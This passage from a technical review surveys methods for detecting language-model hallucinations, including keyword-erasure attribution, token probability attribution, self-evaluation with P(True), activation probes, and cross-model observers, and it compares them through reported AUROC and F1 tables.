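If removing "Warner Bros. Records" lowers the preference for Clapton over Stewart from 0.8 to −0.3, the effect is 1.1 and the preferred answer changes to Stewart. This method is attribution by erasure, restricted to a few keywords and two answers.

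A keyword's strong effect does not by itself indicate an error. In a related test on questions about scientists, the average effect of a keyword was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Tong and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they delete an influential keyword and measure the effects of the remaining ones. They expected this to reveal a strong preference for the correct answer if the model's original answer was wrong, and no clear preference if it was right. A classifier trained on the effects from both stages makes the final prediction.

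The table shows AUROCs with Llama-3.1-8B. ScientistQA asks which of two scientists fits a description, and its "known" subset contains questions where a separate test showed that the model had the relevant knowledge. DROP tests reading comprehension, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage keyword removal | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
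| Best detector using activations | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first column is the most interesting because it covers errors that the model had the knowledge to avoid, and semantic entropy hardly detects them. Keyword removal evidently finds some errors that uncertainty scores miss. ScientistQA suits the method, since each question has exactly two candidates that share some attributes. But the detector also reached 0.93 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without further training, so it hadn't just memorised facts about scientists.

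Another experiment supports the proposed cause. Tong and colleagues trained three models further on facts about invented people, and repeated some facts more often for one person than for another. All three models came to favor the person who appeared more often with a fact in the training data, although the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

The method takes a lot of compute, because it runs the model again for every keyword and repeats the process after each deletion. Using input gradients to choose which keywords to test lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006 in the table's five columns. Here an attribution method that needs less compute seems good enough to choose candidates for a more direct test.

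### Dividing a token's probability among sources

Attribution can also be restricted to a few sources inside the model. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds on ReDeEP, a hallucination detector from Sun and colleagues (2025). When a model answers from a retrieved document, ReDeEP treats a hallucination as a conflict between the document and knowledge stored in the model's feed-forward (fully connected) layers. Hallucinations typically occur when the stored knowledge outweighs the document.

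Lu and colleagues argue that two sources are too few, and divide each token's probability among seven. A model's internal state changes step by step as each component adds to it. TPA converts the state after every step into a provisional probability for the token that the model eventually wrote, and credits each component with the change it caused:

$$P = \Delta P_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{(l)} + \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^{(l)}\right) + \Delta P_{\text{norm}}$$

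The terms are the initial embedding, the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the $L$ layers, and a final normalisation that rescales the state. Take a model with one layer and a token whose final probability is 0.80:

| | Provisional probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After attention | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| After the feed-forward part | 0.26 | −0.05 |
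| After the final normalisation | 0.80 | 0.54 |

TPA then divides the contribution from attention among the question, the retrieved passage, the earlier answer tokens and the current token, in proportion to attention weights. If there is only one head and 70% of its attention is on the passage, the passage receives 0.21.

The contributions always add up to the token's probability, but each one may not be meaningful on its own. When a layer has several heads, TPA gives the largest share of the attention contribution to the head that raised the token's logit most. If the layer's attention lowers the probability overall, that head is assigned the largest share of the decrease. TPA also computes the provisional probabilities without the final normalisation, so the large contribution from that step could partly be a correction for omitting it earlier.

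The last step is to average each source's contribution separately for each part of speech in the answer, such as nouns or numbers, because little reliance on the passage is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. This gives 126 numbers per answer (7 sources times 18 parts of speech), which go to a classifier built from decision trees. The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth. Novo is a rival method based on the size of attention heads' outputs.

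| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| Novo | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| TPA | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

TPA was the best of the three on every model except Llama-3-8B. (Claude Opus 4.6 provided the labels for Qwen3-8B. In a check on 450 other answers, it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.) When Lu and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead of by part of speech, F1 on RAGTruth fell by 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points, so grouping by part of speech helps modestly.

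The seven contributions add up to the token's probability, so the classifier also receives information about the model's confidence. The main comparison doesn't include a detector that groups plain probabilities by part of speech, so dividing the probability into sources may account for less of the result than it appears to. Some of the result could also come from recognising the task, as with any score for whole answers on RAGTruth.

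The patterns the classifier learns from one model don't always apply to others. A large contribution to numbers from the final normalisation was a strong sign of hallucination in Llama-2-7B but of correct text in Llama-2-13B. A fixed rule would fail on one of them, so each model needs its own labelled answers. Extracting the features took about 20 seconds per answer.

*Usable XAI* (2024) applies the same idea to the prompt, with a detector that groups attributions by the part of speech of the prompt's words. The answers came from ChatGPT, whose gradients weren't available, so the paper computed the attributions with a smaller open model, Vicuna-7B.

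### Using attribution to choose which tokens to examine

Another possibility is to let attribution do the restricting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAFaCT*, use it to decide which tokens of an answer deserve a closer look:

1. Train a small classifier to predict from the activations at the answer's last token whether the answer is factual.
2. Attribute the classifier's prediction to the answer's tokens with DeepLIFT, which compares the model's activations with those for a baseline of blank padding tokens.
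3. Keep the tokens with the highest scores, and pass their activations in order through a second network.
4. Compare the result with the most similar factual and hallucinated answers in the training data.

The attribution here explains the classifier's prediction, not why the language model wrote a word. A token gets a high score if it affected that prediction, whether or not the token depended on the right part of the prompt.

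On five question-answering datasets, LAFaCT's average AUROC was 0.86 with Llama-2-7B and 0.87 with both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5. The best competing detector, MIND, reached 0.83 to 0.85. With Llama-2-7B, LAFaCT's lead was over four percentage points on GSM8K and on medical questions, where answers often exceed 100 tokens, but it was marginally behind another detector on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. This pattern is consistent with token selection helping, because a short answer has little irrelevant text to remove. But LAFaCT also has a different network and training objective from its competitors, so its lead doesn't measure how much attribution adds.

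### What someone has to know beforehand

Each restriction requires information that an unrestricted map doesn't.

| | Information needed | Who or what supplied it in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Probe | The words that state each constraint | Question templates |
| Contrastive attribution | The first wrong token and a better one | Language models and human checkers |
| Keyword removal | A rival answer and a list of keywords | The dataset, or a language model for open questions |
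| TPA | The part of speech of each answer token, and where the passage begins and ends | An automatic tagger and the prompt's layout |

Parts of speech are the easiest to obtain for ordinary prose, but a tagger designed for English sentences may not work on program code. Constraint words are easy to find when only a name or date changes from one prompt to the next. They are much harder to find in a request such as "Which of her later novels is closest to the first one?", where "her" refers to an earlier message and "closest" has no exact test. In a summarization task, almost any sentence of the source could be a constraint.

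A rival answer is easy to find when the choice is between a few names or dates, since the model's second most probable answer might do. It is less useful when the model lacks the fact. If a model invents "Ellingsworth" as the designer of a bridge, its next answer is probably another invented name, and removing keywords can't reveal an answer that the model never learned. This fits the results on ScientistQA, where missing knowledge caused 15% of the errors in the known subset and 43% in the full set, and the detector's AUROC was 0.12 lower on the full set.

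## Can a model flag its own errors?

The simplest way to check an answer is to ask the model that wrote it, but a model can also flag an error without being asked. Suppose a model has no information about who designed a bridge, and the invented name "Ellingsworth" is its most likely answer. It could flag the problem in any of these ways:

- It writes the name, but replies "no" when someone asks whether the answer is correct.
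- It writes the name and replies "yes", but its probabilities or activations contain a signal that a detector can read.
- It writes that it doesn't know.

A model may be able to do one of these and fail at the others. Its activations can contain a clear sign of an error that its replies don't reflect. It may also answer "no" when asked whether a guess is correct, yet still guess every time, especially if its training rewarded guessing. Evidence for one ability is therefore weak evidence for the others.

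### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a standard way of asking, called P(True):

1. Ask the model a question and sample an answer.
2. Start a new prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. Read the probability that the model gives to "(A)". This is P(True).

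When a correct answer can be worded in several ways, the model's probability is split among them, so each wording gets a lower probability. This doesn't lower P(True), because each verdict, true or false, has only one wording.

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics and programming. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

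Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers. In this version, P(True) can reflect agreement between samples, much as semantic entropy does. Most of these tests used base models, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that the method may work less well after post-training.

### Checking step by step

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, asked for a written verdict instead of a probability. A model first paraphrased 26,803 true sentences, then changed one keyword in each paraphrase to make it false. For example, it changed a musician's country from Scotland to Ireland. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The false-alarm rates below are derived from the reported precision, given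 that half of the sentences were false.

| | False sentences caught | True sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate verdict | 21.9% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 58.2% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate verdict | 23.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 58.4% | 10% |

Reasoning nearly tripled both the share of false sentences that GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged and the share of true sentences it flagged. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 73.5%. But if only 5% of the sentences had been false, about four in five of the model's warnings after reasoning would have been wrong.

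GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, first offered to developers in 2023. The errors were also not really its own. It wrote "Ireland" because the prompt told it to write something false, whereas a hallucinating model has often assigned the false word a high probability. To check how realistic the sentences were, Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed word and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false word 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that the sentences resemble real hallucinations, but the model did not choose the false word in about 97% of cases.

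Detection depended heavily on the subject. After reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more visitors. Reasoning seems to help a model use facts it has learned, so it does little to help the model catch errors on subjects it has learned little about.

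### Self-evaluation against other methods

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in each claim from 1 to 10, with five other detectors. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, wrote the answers. The table gives the AUROC over all 600 answers.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.69 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.64 |
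| A classifier that checks claims against the available evidence | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| A separate judge model | 0.51 |
| Retrieved text plus a classifier | 0.45 |

Self-evaluation's first place depends on how the results are averaged. When Cherif instead averaged over combinations of model and dataset, agreement between samples came first, with 0.69 against 0.63 for self-evaluation, though the difference was not statistically significant.

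As with RAGTruth, a score could do well on the pooled answers just by separating the datasets, because 93% of the answers were wrong on one dataset and 2.5% on another. On ordinary search questions, where 74% of the answers were wrong, self-evaluation's AUROC was only 0.56. There is also some doubt about what the program calculated, because Cherif defines self-evaluation as a rating but later explains its success by the similarity of several sampled answers.

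These models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with model size, so larger models may well do better.

### Signals in the activations

A probe trained on a model's activations can look for signs of error without asking the model anything. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. Their main finding was that activations at the words that give the answer predict whether it is right better than activations at the end of the sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word is "Hartford". They call such words the "exact answer" and prompt another model to find them.

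The table compares AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of two models. Winobias contains sentences in which gender stereotypes can mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

| | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
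| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On Winobias, asking Mistral-7B whether its own answers were true or false, a method called P(True), detected errors no better than guessing, while a probe on the same model's activations scored 0.92. The activations evidently contain information that the model's true-or-false replies don't. However, the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question and P(True) used no labels, so some of the gap comes from that training.

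The probes didn't transfer well. When Orgad and colleagues trained one on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely detected errors better than the lowest logit, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe may therefore learn what errors look like in one task rather than a general sign of falsehood.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, which improved accuracy on all three datasets. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question on which the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Part of this gain comes from how they sorted the questions, because a group of questions that the model usually gets wrong starts with very low accuracy and has a lot of room for improvement. Still, the probe could often pick out a correct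 answer that the model rarely gave.

Errors that the model repeats seem harder to detect from its activations. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns in the sampled answers. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Repeated sampling also has trouble with these confident errors.

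### Combining a verdict with internal signals

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, combine asking with probing in a method called LaaB. It relies on the fact that a model's verdict on its own answer is another piece of generated text, which can also be wrong:

1. Train a classifier on the activations for the answer, to predict whether the answer is correct.
2. Ask the model whether the answer is correct, and record its "yes" or "no".
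3. Train a second classifier on the activations for that verdict, to predict whether the verdict is correct.
4. Train the two classifiers to agree. After a "yes", the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong. After a "no", exactly one of them is right.

If the model says "no" and the second classifier gives that verdict an 80% chance of being right, the answer's estimated chance of being right is 20%. Training moves the two classifiers' estimates for the answer towards each other. After training, LaaB uses only the first classifier, so checking an answer takes no extra model run.

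The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and hallucinated answers, over four question datasets. The classifiers here take a layer's activations at the last token as input.

| | The model's own verdict | Classifier alone | Classifier with LaaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
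| Mistral-7B | 47.3% | 73.9% | 74.8% |

LaaB adds only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, but the gain is larger on unfamiliar questions. When Mi and colleagues left each dataset out of training and then tested on it, LaaB raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B from 65.8% to 69.0%. The ordinary classifier's lead over the model's own verdict also shrank in this test, from about 13 points to 5. Much of the advantage of reading activations therefore came from training on the datasets used for testing.

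Some of LaaB's gain may have little to do with the verdicts. It correctly classified some answers that both classifiers had got wrong when trained separately, which the logical rule can't explain. Mi and colleagues attribute this to training the classifiers together. Replacing the model's verdicts with random ones would show how much the verdicts contribute.

### Declining to answer

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often models guess on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The October figures below come from its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and the November figure comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

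| Model | Share guessed | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so the comparison is approximate. The differences are still very large. Newer models don't always guess less, as GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier.

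A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell what it knows. Consider two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200/400 = 50% |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 500 | 200/700 = 29% |

Model B declines half of the questions at random and gets 60% of the others right. Its refusals don't depend on what it knows, yet its rate is much lower than Model A's. The share guessed is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy, which suggests that the additional refusals were mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

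To decline selectively, a model needs an estimate of its knowledge before it writes the answer. The probes at the end of the question suggest that such information exists, since they had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82 before the model wrote anything. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce such an estimate, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the model and a small added output to predict from the question alone what share of those answers was right.

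On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. Without training on other tasks, the model reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on programming and 0.62 on school mathematics. Adding a relevant source could also raise P(IK). When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% after the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

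An accurate P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, doesn't by itself make the model decline to answer. Someone has to choose a threshold below which the model declines, or train it to write "I don't know" when the estimate is low. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer may still have a usable internal estimate that doesn't affect what it writes.

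### Does a model have privileged access to its own knowledge?

A model has privileged access if it can learn something about itself more reliably than an outsider can. A model might have such access because the same weights produce its answers and its statements about those answers, so the statements could draw on information that isn't in the text.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own hypothetical behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response would be "u". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts of this kind about itself, and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When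 the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. More training examples did not close the gap.

Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22% of the time, although the additional training contained no questions about the model.

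The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it (74.5% against 76.5%).

Using the same weights to answer and to check can also make errors harder to detect. If a model's weights favour 1934 over the correct 1932, they will probably favour "true" when 1934 is the proposed answer, and the check will repeat the mistake. The P(True) prompt contains the answer only as text, without showing that the model wrote it. The model recomputes its activations from that text, so it has little information about how it produced the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily, perhaps because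 a model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without special training for privileged access. They measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was grammatical. A model with privileged access should give replies that match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. The replies did not match better, and their correlation with the probabilities was never above 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

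Song and colleagues object that Binder's team did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better because its existing tendencies already match the behaviour it is predicting. A stronger test would be to train a model very similar to Llama to predict Llama's behaviour. But Song's and Binder's results don't contradict each other, because Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training.

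*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can appear to introspect without doing so. The researchers had four OpenAI and Google models write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real temperature. A model judged its own temperature no better than another model did from the same text. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient who gets their temperature right by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could also do. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

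Even Binder's positive results would help only indirectly with hallucinations. A model could correctly predict that it will answer 1934 without detecting that 1934 is wrong. An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns whether answers are correct. They took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data and examined the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 0.46 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.48 and 0.41.

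They then trained each model to predict the other's knowledge as well as its own. The second model predicted its own knowledge slightly better than the first model predicted it, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. Both models predicted the first model's knowledge equally well, with an AUROC of 0.86. P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly how hard a question is for models in general, with only a small part specific to the model itself.

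## Does another model find the errors better?

A second model might detect errors better because it has learned different facts. If a generator assigns 97% probability to 1934 when that year is wrong, its own uncertainty scores won't reveal the error, but an observer that has learned the right year may give 1934 a very low probability. On the other hand, a model may have privileged access to its own knowledge, which would favor self-detection, but Kadavath and colleagues found only a small advantage for it on trivia.

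### Three uses of a second model

"Cross-model detection" can refer to three methods. An observer model can read the generator's finished text and compute its own signals, such as the probability it would have given to "1934" or its activations at that word. A researcher can train a detector on one model's signals and apply it unchanged to another model's signals on that model's own text. Or several models can answer the same question, and a program can check whether they agree.

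Only the first method tests whether an observer reads a text better than the model that wrote it. A classifier may fail to transfer between models just because they store information differently, and comparing answers doesn't require any model to read the suspicious text.

### A fair test

In a fair test, every observer scores every generator's text. Here are invented AUROCs for two models:

| | A's text | B's text |
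|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Observer B | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Someone who tested only A's text would conclude that the other model is better, by 0.04. Someone who tested only B's text would conclude that self-detection is better, by 0.02. The average advantage of self-detection is

$$\frac{(0.74-0.78)+(0.72-0.70)}{2} = \frac{0.74+0.72-0.70-0.78}{2} = -0.01$$

Model B is the better observer, averaging 0.75 against A's 0.72, and A's errors are easier to find, averaging 0.76 against 0.71 for B's. Neither difference affects the result, because each observer and each text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With more than two models, the equivalent is the average self-detection score minus the average of all the other scores. The detectors also need to be of the same kind and use the same labels and training answers, or the result could reflect those differences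 instead.

This test shows whether having written the text affects how well a model finds the errors in it. Someone who only wants to check A's answers can use B because it scores higher, 0.78 against 0.74, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Attribution from another model

Snyder and colleagues used self-attribution in their tests on factual questions. Cross-model attribution instead estimates which input words would have led the observer to write the generator's words. If the generator wrote "1934" but the observer would have written "1932", the observer's attributions for "1934" explain a choice it wouldn't have made. These attributions can't show which input words the generator relied on, but a detector only needs them to differ between right and wrong answers.

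The hallucination case study in *Usable XAI* is an example. It starts from the idea that a model may follow the command in a prompt and neglect the subject. Asked for a story about the fictitious "King Renoit", for instance, a model might retell *The Three Musketeers*. The detector checks ChatGPT's answers with Vicuna-7B's attributions:

1. Compute the input-times-gradient score of each prompt word for each answer word.
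2. Rescale the scores so that the highest one for each answer word is 10, and set scores of 2 or less to zero.
3. Combine each prompt word's scores in a way that favours words with a broad influence. A word that scores 10 for one answer word and zero for two others gets 1.0, while a word that scores 5 for all three gets 2.4.
4. Average the results by part of speech, which gives 82 numbers per answer, and train a classifier on them.

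The experiment used 632 answers, with a fifth held out for testing. The table compares attributions from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with the fact-checking system FacTool and a fine-tuned classifier from the company Vectara. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall and the share of test answers that were hallucinated, about 88%.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
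|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, Vicuna-7B | 70% | 81% | 74% | 62% |
| Attribution, Mistral-7B | 70% | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| FacTool, using GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 73% | 27% |
| Vectara's classifier | 59% | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 51% | 64% | 50% | 50% |

The F1 of 81% is close to FacTool's 83% but below the 94% that flagging every answer would give. Flagging every answer would also give an accuracy of 88%. The detector that used Mistral-7B's attributions flagged right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. The detector that used Vicuna-7B's did slightly better, but the test set had only about 15 correct answers, so the gap between 62% and 73% is one or two answers. These results are weak evidence that cross-model attribution detects hallucinations.

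The case study also doesn't test self-attribution, because neither Vicuna nor Mistral wrote any of the answers. No published study appears to compare self-attribution with cross-model attribution using gradients on the same text. RAGTruth could be used for such a comparison because it contains answers by Mistral-7B and Llama 2, both open models, so a researcher could compute both models' attributions for both sets of answers. The two models split words into tokens differently, so the researcher would have to add up the token scores within each word before comparing them.

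The closest available comparison uses attention. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, rebuilt an existing detector whose inputs are the average attention each token receives and how widely attention is spread. They used it to find the first token of each hallucinated span in answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The PR-AUC was 0.37 with SmolLM2's own attention and 0.41 with that of Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters. Guessing would score 0.02. A fair test would also compare the two on answers by Gemma 2, because Gemma 2 is the more capable model and the detector might work better with its attention whichever model wrote the text.

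The same attention formula can also suit one model but not another. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) scores each sentence of a clinical summary by its attention to the source. The AUROC was 0.77 with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical data. With Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the score was clearly better than guessing only when it used the highest attention in a sentence rather than the average. A comparison that used the average for both models could therefore favour HuatuoGPT regardless of which one wrote the summary.

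### Another model's probabilities

Uncertainty scores need fewer changes than attributions, since any open model can assign probabilities to a finished text. The probability scores in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) are the mean and the maximum surprisal of the tokens in a sentence. If the generator is closed, a detector can calculate the same scores from a substitute model's probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that the substitution can bias the scores if the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture.

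The bias can help or harm, as two invented cases illustrate. In each, the key word is a single token. The bias can help when the generator confidently writes the wrong year and the observer has learned the right one. It can harm when the generator correctly names an obscure architect whom the observer knows nothing about.

| | Generator's probability | Generator's surprisal | Observer's probability | Observer's surprisal |
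|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, 1934 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Correct but obscure name | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 6.21 |

The observer's surprisal flags the false year, but the generator's does not. However, the observer's surprisal is even higher for the correct name, so any threshold that catches the error also flags the name by mistake. Whether high surprisal more often marks an error or a correct word depends on the subject and on how much the observer has learned about it.

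Yeh and colleagues tested 17 observers but didn't include the probabilities of ChatGPT, which wrote the text, so their test can't show whether ChatGPT would have done better.

### Small models as observers

Most of the evidence on self-detection and observers comes from probes. A probe on an observer can learn patterns that surprisal doesn't capture, such as signs that a sentence contradicts an earlier one.

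O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version in *A Single Direction of Truth*. The observer reads a source text and a continuation written by an OpenAI model, and a linear probe takes the observer's activations at one layer, at the final full stop, as input. Some continuations were sentences about news articles, either accurate or with an invented detail. Others were story endings, some of which contradicted the story, for example by sending a bald character for a haircut.

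The probe reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on the news articles. On the stories, it reached 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with Gemma-2-27B. A rival method, based on the share of the observer's attention that goes to the source, was 5 to 8 percentage points behind on news and scored only 0.48 on the stories. Attention to the source is evidently a poor indicator of whether a sentence follows from it logically.

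The generator was prompted to write these errors, so a comparison with self-detection would mean little even if O'Neill and colleagues had made one. They also acknowledge that a probe may learn to recognise traces of the prompt instead of hallucination. When they ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it rated least like hallucination consistently contained repetition. The probe may therefore partly measure whether a sentence repeats the source, which would work well for news summaries but poorly for contradictory stories.

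Familiarity with the kind of text also helped. After O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 correct story endings, the probe's F1 on the stories rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Some of that gain could come from memorization if the 1,000 endings included correct endings from the test.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used natural errors. They ran RAGTruth answers from six generators, including GPT-4, through seven small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each small model, they extracted eighteen kinds of signal, such as activation strength and each attention head's attention to the source, and trained a set of classifiers on them.

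The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.84 for every reader, although the largest had eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Singh and colleagues conclude that small readers are nearly as good as large ones. The range may also be narrow because three of the eighteen signals are the same for every reader: the score of a separate hallucination classifier, the ratio of the answer's length to the source's, and the number of words the two share.

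Singh and colleagues also report that attention to the source and the entropy of that attention account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers. But these two signals make up between 85% and 96% of the individual features, because each attention head has one of each. They would therefore have about that much importance even if their features were no more useful than the others.

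All seven readers scored higher than ReDeEP, which detects errors from the generator's own internal signals and had an AUROC of about 0.73 to 0.75 in this comparison. This doesn't show that observers detect errors better than the generator itself can, because ReDeEP combines only two scores, while the readers used hundreds of features. The experiment also can't test how well the readers' method works for self-detection, because none of the seven wrote any of the answers.

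### SmolLM2 against Mistral-7B

Gupta and Buscaldi compared using a model to detect errors in its own answers with using other models to do so. In their main experiment, a model reads an answer, and a classifier uses the activations from ten of the model's layers to label each token as correct, the start of a hallucination or the continuation of one. Across five kinds of classifier, the F1 for finding the starts of hallucinations in SmolLM2's answers was 0.31 to 0.35 when SmolLM2 itself read them, 0.37 to 0.41 with a small Qwen model, 0.39 to 0.48 with Gemma 2 and 0.33 to 0.51 with Gemma 4.

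All three observers are more capable than SmolLM2, so Gupta and Buscaldi also had SmolLM2 read RAGTruth answers written by the much larger Mistral-7B. The table compares SmolLM2's results with those of Mistral-7B reading its own answers. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of 0.005.

| Classifier | PR-AUC, Mistral | PR-AUC, SmolLM2 | F1, Mistral | F1, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
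| Reads the whole sequence | 0.205 | 0.193 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adds rules about the order of labels | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Adds rules and attention | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
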